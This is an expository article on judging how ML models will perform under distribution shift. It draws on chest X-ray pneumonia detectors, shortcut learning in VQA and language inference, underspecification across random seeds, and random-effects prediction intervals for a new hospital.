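# Testing models on several related learning problems as evidence of how they will perform under distribution shift

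## What does a test score show, and what more does a claim about deployment need?

A machine learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than hand-written rules. Developers train it on one collection of data and measure its performance on another, the test set, which they held back during training. The test score describes performance on data that resemble the test set, but users usually want to know how the model will do on their own data, which come from other places, people and later dates. Distribution shift is a difference between the process that produced the training or test data and the process that produces the data in use.

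Developers can try to narrow the gap between a test score and the forecast that users want by testing the model on several related datasets instead of one, and by running a pilot, a limited trial in conditions like those of the intended use. The evidence that either adds depends on what a single score already shows.

Suppose a company builds a model that estimates the probability of pneumonia from a chest X-ray. The company trains it on X-rays from one hospital, finds that it correctly classifies 90% of 1,000 further X-rays from that hospital, and offers it to hospitals elsewhere. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied a similar situation with real data in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained detectors on X-rays from American hospital systems and tested them on new X-rays from the same systems and from others. They measured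 performance by AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The detector trained at Mount Sinai Hospital scored 0.802 on new Mount Sinai images, 0.717 on images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and 0.756 on images from a network in Indiana. The drop at NIH was statistically clear. The drop in Indiana was not, but the Indiana data included only 39 pneumonia cases, so the study could easily have missed a real drop there.

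### Tasks, learning problems and benchmarks

"Pneumonia detection" can mean a medical problem or a particular set of labelled images. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) separates the two by distinguishing tasks from learning problems. A task is a problem stated in words, independently of any dataset, such as "detect pneumonia in chest X-rays". Tasks form a hierarchy, and this one falls under medical image classification, which falls under image classification. A learning problem is a dataset of inputs and correct answers together with a metric, a rule for scoring a model's answers. The company's 1,000 labelled X-rays make one learning problem with accuracy as the metric and another with AUC. The NIH and Indiana images provide more learning problems for the same task. A benchmark is a learning problem that a research community uses as a public measure of progress on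 a task, usually with a leaderboard.

The definition includes the metric because a program can score well on one metric and poorly on another. Only 1.2% of the NIH X-rays were labeled with pneumonia, so a program that always answered "no pneumonia" would be 98.8% accurate on them but have an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than chance.

The data in a learning problem come from a setting: a place, time, population or scenario. One hospital in one year is a setting, and so is its emergency department, so a model can encounter a new setting within the same hospital. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports a COVID-19 classifier with an AUC of 0.76 on one set of chest X-rays and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, whose collection period ran eleven months later. A shift over time is only one possible explanation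 for the drop, and the researchers also re-split the original data 200 times to study the effect of the partition.

Liao and colleagues make the same distinction between evaluation failures. Internal validity concerns whether a result is sound for the one learning problem it was measured on. Copies of training images in the test set undermine it. In CIFAR-100, a popular set of small photographs, 10% of the test images had duplicates in the training set, and removing these duplicates lowered performance by up to 14% in relative terms. Zech and colleagues guarded against a similar leak by keeping each NIH or Mount Sinai patient's images on the same side of the split. External validity concerns whether a result carries over to other learning problems, to the task or to practical use. A result can have internal validity but lack external validity, for instance because the model relies on a shortcut,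 a feature that predicts the label in some datasets but is not part of the task.

### From the test set to the hospital behind it

The internal part of the problem has a clean mathematical form. Let $f$ be the model, let the test set hold $n$ inputs $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, and let $\ell$ be the metric, written as an error. The empirical error is the average error on the test set:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

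For accuracy, $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The company's detector made 100 mistakes on 1,000 X-rays, so its empirical error is 0.10. The expected error is the average over all the data that the same process could produce:

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X), Y)]$$

Here $P$ is the distribution of X-rays and labels at the test hospital. Nobody can compute $R_P(f)$, because nobody has the whole of $P$. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list three conditions that together allow $\hat{R}(f)$ to serve as an estimate of it:

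1. The test data are independent of the model.
2. The test data are independent draws from one distribution.
3. The test data are numerous enough.

If a company tries forty versions of its detector on the same 1,000 X-rays and reports the best one, the model is no longer independent of the test data. In theory this can greatly widen the margin of error, but the effect has been smaller in practice. Liao and colleagues report little or no overfitting from years of reusing well-known test sets, including those from more than 100 Kaggle competitions, though most of this evidence concerns classification.

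No test can directly confirm that the data are independent draws from one distribution, because that depends on how they were collected. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) discusses a common violation of this assumption, in which labels exist only for a biased subset of cases. For example, a hospital may have confirmed diagnoses only for patients whom doctors sent for further examination. Its test set is then a sample of patients whom doctors already suspected of having the disease.

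Sample size is the easiest of the three to handle. The standard error of an accuracy $p$ on $n$ cases is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For 90% accuracy on 1,000 X-rays, this is just under one percentage point, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 88% to 92%. With 100 X-rays, the interval would be about 84% to 96%.

All of this applies only to $P$. A buyer's hospital has a different distribution $Q$, and the buyer cares about $R_Q(f)$. The difference between $R_Q(f)$ and $R_P(f)$ does not shrink as $n$ grows. Testing on a million X-rays from the first hospital would estimate the error there to within a fraction of a percentage point, but would leave the error at the second hospital as uncertain as before. Readers can therefore easily mistake a narrow confidence interval from a single-site test for a precise estimate of the error elsewhere.

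### How the data can differ

*Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes shifts through the factorisation $P(X,Y) = P(Y \mid X)P(X)$. Either the inputs change, $P(X)$, or the relation between inputs and labels does, $P(Y \mid X)$. The joint distribution also factors as $P(X \mid Y)P(Y)$, which is the natural form when the frequency of the disease changes. The definitions of label shift and concept shift below follow the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026). $G$ is the patient's subgroup.

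| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays fixed | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | the inputs, $P(X)$ | $P(Y \mid X)$ | The new hospital has scanners from another maker |
| Label shift, or prevalence shift | how common each label is, $P(Y)$ | $P(X \mid Y)$ | Pneumonia is far rarer among the new hospital's patients |
| Concept shift | the relation of label to input, $P(Y \mid X)$ | often $P(X)$ | The new hospital counts a "possible pneumonia" as a positive |
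| Subpopulation shift | the share of each group, $P(G)$ | $P(X,Y \mid G)$ | The new hospital X-rays mostly inpatients, the old one mostly outpatients |

*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) counts a change in the mix of subgroups as a kind of covariate shift, since it alters what the images look like. It deserves its own row because its effect on a score can be calculated with simple arithmetic. Suppose the detector is right for 95% of outpatients and 80% of inpatients. Its overall accuracy will be 92% at a hospital with four outpatients to every inpatient and 83% at one with the opposite ratio, although its accuracy on each kind of patient is the same at both hospitals.

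Prevalence has an even larger effect on some measures and none on others. Zech and colleagues set the Mount Sinai detector's threshold on each test set so that it caught about 95% of pneumonia cases. At Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of X-rays were positive, 48% of the flagged images were pneumonia cases. At NIH, where 1.2% were positive, the share was 1.4%. Most of that drop follows from prevalence alone, since Mount Sinai's error rates at NIH's prevalence would give a share of about 2%. The AUC compares positives with negatives and does not depend on how many there are of each. A pure label shift would have left it at 0.802, so something else must have contributed to the drop to 0.717.

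There were several possible causes. Most Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The Mount Sinai labels were also more liberal, since an image was labeled positive wherever a radiologist mentioned the finding as a possibility. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) calls this kind of labeling difference "annotation shift". Zech and colleagues could not fully separate the causes, which is normal when comparing two hospitals. The distinction still matters in practice because, according to Roschewitz and colleagues, a light recalibration of the model's outputs can often correct for a prevalence shift but can make matters worse when the real cause is a change in the images.

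### The chain from a score to a decision

Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow their framework from psychological testing, where validity theory studies what someone may conclude from a test result. They mainly argue that a score supports a conclusion only in combination with further assumptions. They divide the reasoning from benchmark to action into separate inferences, four of which matter to a hospital considering buying the detector.

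Generalisation is the inference from a score of 90% on the 1,000 test X-rays to a score of about 90% on further X-rays from the same hospital. It assumes the three conditions above, which a careful company can come close to meeting.

Extrapolation then extends the result to other relevant benchmarks, such as labelled X-rays from other hospitals. It assumes that performance holds up across related learning problems and distributions, and that scores on one metric help predict scores on others. Only data can support these assumptions, and researchers often collect little of it. Liao and colleagues examined 103 papers from major machine learning conferences and found that they used an average of 4.1 datasets each, and that more than 65% used three or fewer.

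Conceptualisation is the step from a set of benchmarks to the task itself. It assumes that the learning problem captures the essential aspects of the task, that the data represent the relevant classes, and that the metric reflects what it means to do the task well. Support for these assumptions comes mostly from argument and knowledge of the field. For pneumonia, the argument has a known weakness. Zech and colleagues point out that a positive X-ray is necessary but not sufficient for the diagnosis, which also depends on the patient's history and symptoms. A detector that reproduces radiologists' reports perfectly is good at finding signs consistent with pneumonia, but saying that it detects pneumonia is a stronger claim.

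The decision inference goes from performance on the task to a rule of action, such as "a radiologist reads flagged X-rays first". It assumes that the rule reflects the costs and benefits of acting on it, is fair across groups of patients, and has no bad effects on the system as a whole. The Indiana result shows how a decision can fail even when the score looks tolerable. The Mount Sinai detector's AUC in Indiana was 0.756, not far below its AUC at Mount Sinai. But at the threshold where it caught nearly all the pneumonia cases, it also flagged 91% of the patients without pneumonia, or about 90 flagged images for each real case. These figures are rough because there were only 39 cases. Even so, a radiologist whose queue held nine tenths of all patients would gain very little from the flags.

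Freiesleben and Zezulka note that extrapolation and conceptualisation often merge into one step, and that one failed step can leave the conclusion unsupported even if the others are sound. They also recommend narrowing the conclusion to fit the evidence. A hospital can do this easily, because it only needs to extrapolate to its own setting and then make a decision, not to support a claim about pneumonia detection in general. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) make the same point about AI evaluation more broadly in *Measurement to Meaning*. They treat validity as a property of a claim and its evidence together, and hold that a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured. For example, high scores on mathematics olympiad problems give fair support to a claim about textbook linear algebra but very weak support to a claim about human-level reasoning.

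### Three claims that need different evidence

A company might promise in a sales brochure that the detector will be about 90% accurate at a new hospital, that its accuracy there will not fall below 80%, or that it will beat a rival product. *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (2024) adapts a rule from clinical trials, which is to define the quantity to be estimated before choosing how to estimate it. The rule helps to separate these three promises because each concerns a different quantity. The accuracy of detector $f$ at hospital $Q$ is written $A_Q(f) = 1 - R_Q(f)$.

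"Accuracy will be about 90%" is a claim about the value of $A_Q(f)$ at one new hospital. If the new hospital's data came from the same distribution as the test data, a single good test would be enough to support it. Otherwise, the claim needs results from several hospitals, including their spread as well as their average. Suppose accuracy at five hospitals is 98%, 94%, 90%, 86% and 82%. The average is 90%, but four of the five results are at least four points away from it, and the result at the next hospital may well be too. Statisticians call this spread, excluding sampling error, between-setting variance.

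"Accuracy will not fall below 80%" is a claim about the lowest value of $A_Q(f)$ over every hospital where the detector might run, so the average has little bearing on it. A run of good results doesn't prove the claim, because a single hospital at 78% would refute it. If one hospital in four fell below 80%, ten hospitals picked at random would still all pass about 6% of the time, and hospitals that agree to take part in a test are seldom a random sample. A guaranteed floor needs an assumption about which settings can occur, and test scores can't supply it, however many there are. A buyer should also ask whether the floor is meant to hold for each group of patients or only for the hospital's total.

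"Model A will beat model B" is a claim about the sign of the accuracy difference $A_Q(f_A) - A_Q(f_B)$. It can be true even when predictions of each model's accuracy are wrong. If A and B score 90% and 87% at the test hospital and 78% and 75% at the new one, a prediction that A would stay near 90% was wrong, but the prediction that A would beat B was right. Blurry images or unusual patients tend to lower both models' accuracy, so much of the drop cancels in the difference. Freiesleben and Zezulka find this pattern in the evidence on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, where rankings carry over to new data much better than absolute scores do. Supporting a comparison requires testing both models on the same cases, preferably in several settings. The comparison alone doesn't show whether the better model is good enough to use.

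Rankings of models can also be unreliable. In the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition to predict life outcomes for American teenagers, the top model for school grades changed in more than half of the resamplings of the test data. The 2024 paper on clinical-trial methods describes common evaluation procedures that put models in the wrong order with high probability, even when the true differences are large. The order can also depend on the setting. In the data of Zech and colleagues, the detector from Mount Sinai scored higher than the one from NIH on Mount Sinai images (0.802 to 0.695) but lower on NIH images (0.717 to 0.750), though the confidence intervals for the NIH images overlap.

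## Why do several agreeing results count for more than one?

If the pneumonia detector from Mount Sinai had scored equally well at NIH and in Indiana, most buyers would trust it more than after one good score. Liao and colleagues recommend testing on several learning problems for the same reason. If a method brings gains in a variety of contexts, we can be more confident about how it will do on the next learning problem for the same task. How much confidence we gain depends on what the agreeing results rule out.

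Suppose a detector classifies 90% of one hospital's X-rays correctly. It may have learned to find signs of the disease, or it may have learned a shortcut, such as a mark that the scanner on the sickest patients' ward leaves on its images. If the mark is as strongly correlated with the disease in the test set as it was in training, both explanations predict a score of about 90%, so the score doesn't favor either. More X-rays from the same hospital won't help, because the mark will be correlated with the disease in those too.

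X-rays from a hospital without such a scanner can separate the two explanations. A detector that learned the disease should score about as well there as before, while one that relies on the mark should do little better than guess. A good score is evidence against the shortcut and a poor score is evidence for it, though the new images may be harder for some other reason. Good scores on more datasets can provide evidence against other shortcuts in the same way, provided those shortcuts don't work in them. Nobody has a full list of the shortcuts a model might use, so agreement can make it more probable that the detector learned the disease but can't prove it.

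### Shortcuts that ordinary test sets missed

Doctors often treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a chest drain, a tube that shows up on later X-rays. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model trained on a public NIH collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. The team then checked the pneumothorax cases in the test set and found that 80% had a drain. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged images that show the condition, was 0.90 with a drain and 0.60 without. Patients without a drain most need the diagnosis, since an untreated collapsed lung can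 kill.

These figures alone don't prove that the model used the drain, because the images with drains also had more reliable labels. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides more direct evidence. Its models assigned a higher probability to a collapsed lung when a drain was visible, whether or not the patient had the condition. This happened in both the NIH collection and CheXpert, another large set of chest X-rays. A researcher who trained a detector on one collection and tested it on the other could therefore get good scores on both because of the same shortcut.

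*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) repeated its main result on a second dataset, chosen because of a known flaw in the first. Labels in the first, from the NIH, came from the text of radiology reports, and some positive labels belong to images taken after treatment. In the second dataset, a radiologist had outlined each collapsed lung. The outlines guard against wrong labels, but the images may still show chest drains.

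A similar problem arose in visual question answering, where a model receives a photograph and a question about it. The people who wrote the questions for VQA, a popular dataset for this task, could see the photographs, so they tended to ask about things that were there. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) point out in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that a program answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a..." would score 87% on those questions without using the image or reading the rest of the question.

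Goyal and colleagues built a second dataset in which this would not work. For each question, they asked workers to find a similar photograph that gave the question a different answer. A program that ignores the image has to get one of the two wrong. The workers found no suitable photograph for 22% of the questions, so the new dataset reduced the bias without removing it. The researchers then compared the scores of models trained on the original data across the two datasets. On yes/no questions, the score of the 2016 VQA competition winner fell from 81.2% to 70.4%, and that of HieCoAtt, another leading model, fell from 80.0% to 67.6%. HieCoAtt gave the same answer for both photographs in 59.9% of pairs and got both right in only 13.5%.

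Some of the drop may have come from the paired photographs looking alike, which makes the task harder. But retraining the competition winner on the same amount of balanced data brought its yes/no score back to 74.9%, as one would expect if relying on the wording had caused part of the loss. Goyal and colleagues also suspected that the shortcut was making very different models look the same. The top four entries in the 2016 competition were within 0.15 percentage points of each other on yes/no questions.

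Natural language inference is the most controlled of these cases. A model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, meaning that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected, with good reason, that models were using word overlap instead of meaning. MNLI, a standard dataset for the task, has 2,419 training examples in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, and the premise entails the hypothesis in all but 261 of them.

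The researchers wrote a test called HANS, with 30,000 sentence pairs covering three versions of the rule. In half of the pairs the rule gives the right answer and in half it gives the wrong one, so a model that follows it scores near 100% on one half and near zero on the other. BERT, a leading language model at the time, scored 84% on MNLI and had the following results on HANS:

| Rule | Pair on which the rule fails | BERT's accuracy where the rule is right | BERT's accuracy where the rule is wrong |
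|---|---|---|---|
| Any sentence made of the premise's words follows | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| Any unbroken run of the premise's words follows | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| Any complete clause or phrase in the premise follows | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

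Guessing would give 50% in every cell. People also find HANS harder than MNLI. Workers recruited online averaged 76% on HANS, but they did about equally well on its two halves (75% and 77%). BERT's errors fell almost entirely on one half, which difficulty alone can't explain.

MNLI had few counterexamples to the overlap rule even though it contained several genres of writing. McCoy and colleagues conjectured that this shortage came from the way crowd workers write sentence pairs, and that any dataset collected this way would share it. If they are right, a high score on a second crowdsourced dataset in a new genre would have been little evidence of whether a model relied on that rule.

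They also tried to fix the problem by adding 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data. BERT's accuracy rose to about 100% on every part of HANS, and its MNLI score barely changed (84.1% to 84.4%). They then tested it on a separate set of sentences built around comparisons, such as whether one animal is nastier than another. On the pairs where the overlap rule fails, accuracy rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. The near-perfect HANS score therefore overstated the improvement, because the model had been trained on sentences of exactly that form.

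### Equal test scores, different models

A model can learn a shortcut even when the training data do not force it to. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, distinguish two situations. In the first, the most accurate model on the training distribution has to use the shortcut. This can happen when a skin cancer classifier is trained on photographs in which doctors had drawn ink around suspicious lesions, because the ink carries information that the rest of the picture may not. In the second, which they call underspecification, the same training procedure can produce many models with equally good test scores, only some of which use the shortcut. Which model the developer gets then depends on arbitrary details such as the random seed, a number that sets the model's starting weights and the order of the training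 data.

D'Amour and colleagues tested this by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. The copies performed almost identically on the usual test images, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. The researchers then ran stress tests, which probe for particular weaknesses. On heavily pixelated images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times the spread on normal images. The copies differed less on other stress tests, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points on images with altered brightness and 0.2 on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual positions and places.

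The copies that did best under one kind of corruption were not reliably the best under another. The 95% confidence intervals for the correlations between corruption types all included zero, as did those for the correlations with normal ImageNet accuracy. With 50 copies, the analysis could have missed a weak correlation. The copies also had equal ImageNet accuracy, so the result doesn't show whether generally better classifiers also do better on other datasets. It does show that passing one stress test is a poor substitute for passing a different one.

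The same happened with a medical model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The team trained ten copies and tested them on a type of camera absent from the training data. The AUC varied more between copies on the new camera than on the standard test set. There were only 287 images from the new camera, against 3,712 in the standard set, but the difference was still larger than chance would easily explain in a test that allowed for sample size (p = 0.007). Two of the copies also had almost the same calibration (the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies) on all four familiar cameras, but clearly different calibration on the new one.

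The effect was largest for word overlap. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT on MNLI, and all of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on it. On HANS pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the copies as two groups, one that uses sentence structure with some success and one that behaves almost as if word order did not exist. Testing a copy on HANS would show which group it belongs to, but its MNLI score can't.

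These results also limit what we can infer about a training procedure from a good score. If a company's detector passes five tests and the company then replaces it with a version retrained from a new seed, the test results are for the old version.

### How much each agreeing result adds

We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much agreement should raise confidence. Suppose a buyer thinks a detector is equally likely to have learned the task ($T$) or a shortcut ($S$). The buyer sets a pass mark and tests the detector on several datasets. A detector that learned the task passes each one with probability 0.9, while one that learned a shortcut passes with probability 0.3, because the shortcut works in some datasets. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true ones for a real detector.

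Each pass is three times as probable under $T$ as under $S$, so it multiplies the odds in favour of $T$ by 3. If the results are independent, meaning that under either explanation a pass on one dataset doesn't change the chance of a pass on another, four passes give

$$\frac{P(T \mid \text{4 passes})}{P(S \mid \text{4 passes})} = \frac{0.5}{0.5}\times\left(\frac{0.9}{0.3}\right)^4 = 81$$

Odds of 81 to 1 are a probability of 98.8%. A single pass would have given 3 to 1, or 75%.

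Now suppose all four datasets come from the same hospital and contain the same scanner mark, so a detector either passes all of them or fails all of them. The first pass moves the odds to 3 to 1, and the other three add nothing because they were certain after the first. The buyer has the same four good scores as before but should be only 75% confident.

A failure counts for more than a pass in this example. Its probability is 0.1 under $T$ and 0.7 under $S$, so it divides the odds by 7. Three independent passes and one failure leave odds of about 3.9 to 1, or 79%, only slightly better than one pass alone. A pass on a test aimed at a known shortcut can also be stronger evidence than several passes on general tests. If a model that relies on the shortcut would pass only 2% of the time, as with the harder half of HANS, a single pass gives odds of 45 to 1, compared with 27 to 1 for three ordinary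 passes.

The example allows only two explanations for the detector's results, but a real model's results have more. Suppose the buyer also allows a 10% chance that the detector uses a shortcut that works in every available dataset, as the drain might in both chest X-ray collections, and divides the other 90% equally between $T$ and $S$. After four independent passes, the probability of $T$ is 81%. Further passes on datasets of this kind cannot raise it above 82%, because a detector that uses this shortcut passes as often as one that learned the task. To go higher, the buyer needs a dataset in which the shortcut fails.

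### The effective number of datasets

Most collections of datasets lie somewhere between full independence and complete overlap. Statisticians describe such cases with an effective sample size. Suppose the scores on $n$ datasets each vary around the model's long-run average with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two of them have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their mean is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl(1+(n-1)\rho\bigr)$$

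With $m$ independent datasets the variance would be $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent datasets that would estimate the average equally well:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Ten datasets with a correlation of 0.5 count as $10/5.5$, or about 1.8, independent datasets. As the number of datasets $n$ grows, the effective number approaches but never exceeds $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation.

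| Correlation between results | 3 datasets | 10 datasets | 100 datasets | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

Three datasets with a correlation of 0.1 carry more information about the average than a hundred with a correlation of 0.5. A developer who can afford one more test will usually learn more from a dataset from a different source, with different equipment and labellers, than from another sample like those already tested.

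The formula assumes that every pair of datasets is equally related, which is rarely true, and a developer with only a handful of scores can't estimate $\rho$ well. It also describes only the precision of an average. A forecast for one new hospital needs a prediction interval, which also accounts for differences between hospitals. Training data can be another source of overlap, since a language model may have seen material from several tests during training and score well on all of them for that reason.

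### How many datasets researchers use

Liao and colleagues took a random sample of papers published between 2016 and 2021 and removed those that did not use benchmarks. The remaining papers used an average of 4.1 datasets and 2.2 metrics. These figures predate the current generation of language models, and the later counts each cover a single subfield.

*Recent Advances and Trends in Research Paper Recommender Systems* (2025) surveys systems that recommend research papers. Of the works it covers, 79% used one or two datasets and another 11% used three. The few that used many more had typically made several versions of one base dataset, so their effective number of datasets was probably much lower than the count.

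The counts are far higher in research on SMOTE, a technique that creates artificial examples of a rare class so that a model has more of them to learn from. The review *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) counts 1,756 dataset entries across 73 papers, or about 24 per paper. Many of these entries are splits of the same source, and splits of one small dataset, ecoli, appear in 42 of the 73 papers.

The review also tested whether results agree more on related splits than on unrelated data, using 282 comparisons from eleven papers between a new method and plain SMOTE. Whether the new method won did not depend noticeably on the source of the split, but the size of its margin did. The correlation between datasets can therefore depend on the claim, and related splits may be better evidence that one method beats another than of how large its advantage will be. The review recommends that papers report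 the number of source families alongside the number of datasets and not treat each split as independent evidence.

Counting families works when datasets have a documented common origin, but it would have missed the chest drains, which appear in two separately named collections. In *Why External Validity Matters for Machine Learning Evaluation*, Liao, Taori and Schmidt (2022) advise developers to test on learning problems that cover a diverse range of versions of the task, but they list measuring similarity between datasets as an open problem. Statistical distances between distributions don't capture what researchers know from experience, such as that moving from simulated to real data is usually harder than moving from one region to another.

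They also advise benchmark makers to test how well a model can do while ignoring part of the input, a check that takes less work. Goyal and colleagues found that a model given only the questions scored 48% on the original VQA data, while the best model that also used the photographs scored 60%. If a question-only model does well on two datasets, good scores on both may share a cause unrelated to the images.

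## How can results from several settings be turned into a forecast for a new one?

In an invented example, a company tests its pneumonia detector on 10,000 patients at each of six hospitals and measures accuracies of 0.91, 0.88, 0.86, 0.90, 0.79 and 0.84. A seventh hospital asks what accuracy to expect. The obvious best guess is the average of the six, 0.863, but the hospital also needs to know how wrong that guess could be.

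Medical statisticians face the same problem when they combine trials of one drug run in different places. They usually use random-effects meta-analysis, which treats the settings as a sample from a population of settings, just as the patients in one test are a sample of one hospital's patients. *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis* (Nagashima, Noma and Furukawa, 2018) sets out the model for treatment effects, and the same model works equally well for accuracy.

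### Two sources of variation

Let $Y_k$ be the accuracy measured at hospital $k$ and $\theta_k$ the true accuracy there. The model is

$$Y_k = \theta_k + \epsilon_k, \qquad \theta_k = \mu + u_k$$

Here $\mu$ is the average accuracy over the whole population of hospitals, and $u_k$ is the difference between hospital $k$'s true accuracy and that average. The variance of $u_k$ is the between-setting variance, $\tau^2$. The sampling error $\epsilon_k$ has variance $\sigma_k^2$. The model assumes that $u_k$ and $\epsilon_k$ are independent and normally distributed.

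Some of the variation in the measured accuracies comes from sampling, and an estimate of $\tau^2$ has to remove it. When the hospitals have equal numbers of patients, we can subtract the sampling variance at one hospital from the variance of the measured accuracies. The six accuracies have a variance of 0.001947 and the sampling variance is about 0.000012, which leaves $\hat\tau^2 = 0.001935$. This is a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points, and almost all the measured variation reflects real differences between the hospitals.

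If the hospitals differ in size, the usual methods weight each one by $1/(\sigma_k^2+\tau^2)$. Here $\tau^2$ is so large that a hospital with 100,000 patients would get only about 0.5% more weight than one with 10,000.

### Three intervals from the same data

The company could pool all 60,000 patients and report a 95% confidence interval of 0.861 to 0.866. This interval is a good forecast for new patients from the same six hospitals in the same proportions, but it doesn't account for $\tau^2$.

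The second interval, a confidence interval for the average hospital in the population, runs from about 0.82 to 0.91. It uses a standard error of the mean of $0.0441/\sqrt{6} = 0.018$ and a multiplier of 2.57 from the t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom.

The seventh hospital needs a third interval, because it is one hospital and not the average of all of them. If its true accuracy is $\theta_{new}$ and the forecast is the estimated mean $\hat\mu$, the forecast error splits into two parts:

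$$\theta_{new} - \hat\mu = (\theta_{new} - \mu) - (\hat\mu - \mu)$$

The first part is the new hospital's own distance from the average, with variance $\tau^2$. The second is the error in estimating the average, with variance $\mathrm{SE}^2$. The two are independent, so their variances add, and the prediction interval is

$$\hat\mu \pm t\,\sqrt{\hat\tau^2 + \mathrm{SE}^2}$$

For the six hospitals this gives $0.863 \pm 2.57 \times \sqrt{0.001935 + 0.000324}$, or about 0.74 to 0.99. The multiplier comes from the t distribution instead of the normal because the company estimated the variance from only six numbers. Conventions differ on the degrees of freedom. A widely used version by Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter sets them to the number of settings minus two, which would widen the interval to about 0.73 to 1.00.

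If the company tested a hundred times as many patients at each hospital, the prediction interval would still run from 0.74 to 0.99, because sampling error contributes almost nothing to it. Testing at more hospitals would narrow it. The table assumes that the mean and variation stay the same.

| Hospitals tested | 95% confidence interval for the average hospital | 95% prediction interval for a new hospital |
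|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 to 0.97 | 0.64 to above 1 |
| 6 | 0.82 to 0.91 | 0.74 to 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.84 to 0.88 | 0.77 to 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.85 to 0.87 | 0.78 to 0.95 |

Testing more hospitals would eventually shrink the confidence interval to a point, but the prediction interval would only narrow to about 0.78 to 0.95, because hospitals really do differ. The first hospitals added narrow it the most, which matters for a company with a fixed budget. If the company spread its 60,000 patients over 60 hospitals instead of six, with the same variation between hospitals, the prediction interval would be about 0.77 to 0.95.

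### Why a handful of settings is not enough

Six hospitals are too few to estimate $\tau$ well. If true accuracies follow a normal distribution, the results are consistent with a between-hospital standard deviation anywhere from about 2.8 to 10.8 points. The forecast also depends heavily on which hospitals took part. Without the fifth hospital, the prediction interval would have been 0.791 to 0.965, and that hospital's accuracy of 0.79 would have fallen just outside it.

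Nagashima and colleagues tested the standard formula in simulations. In one set, which imitated typical medical meta-analyses, intervals that should have contained the new result 95% of the time did so about 90% of the time. When studies were of similar size and true differences were large compared with sampling error, the figure stayed close to 95% with five or more studies. The hospital example meets these conditions, but many real collections do not. In *pimeta*, a guide to their software, Nagashima, Noma and Furukawa (2021) advise that the standard formula needs more than 25 studies to be accurate in general, while most meta-analyses have fewer than 20.

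Their own method replaces the single estimate of $\tau^2$ with many values consistent with the data and builds the interval from all of them. Its coverage was close to 95% with as few as three studies, though the simulations drew the true effects from a normal distribution, as the method assumes. The choice of method can change the conclusion. In 22 trials of antidepressants for fibromyalgia pain, where negative numbers mean less pain, the average effect was −0.43, with a confidence interval of −0.55 to −0.30. The standard prediction interval for a new trial was −0.84 to −0.02, which suggests some benefit in nearly every setting. The newer method gave −0.89 to 0.02, which allows for a setting with no benefit.

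### The chance of falling below a threshold

Accuracy can't exceed 1, but the formula can give values above 1, as the first row of the table shows. Analysts therefore often convert each accuracy $p$ to the logit scale, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which has no upper or lower limit. They calculate the interval there and convert its ends back. For the six hospitals this gives about 0.71 to 0.95. The interval now extends further below the average than above it, which makes sense because the detector's accuracy can fall much further than it can rise.

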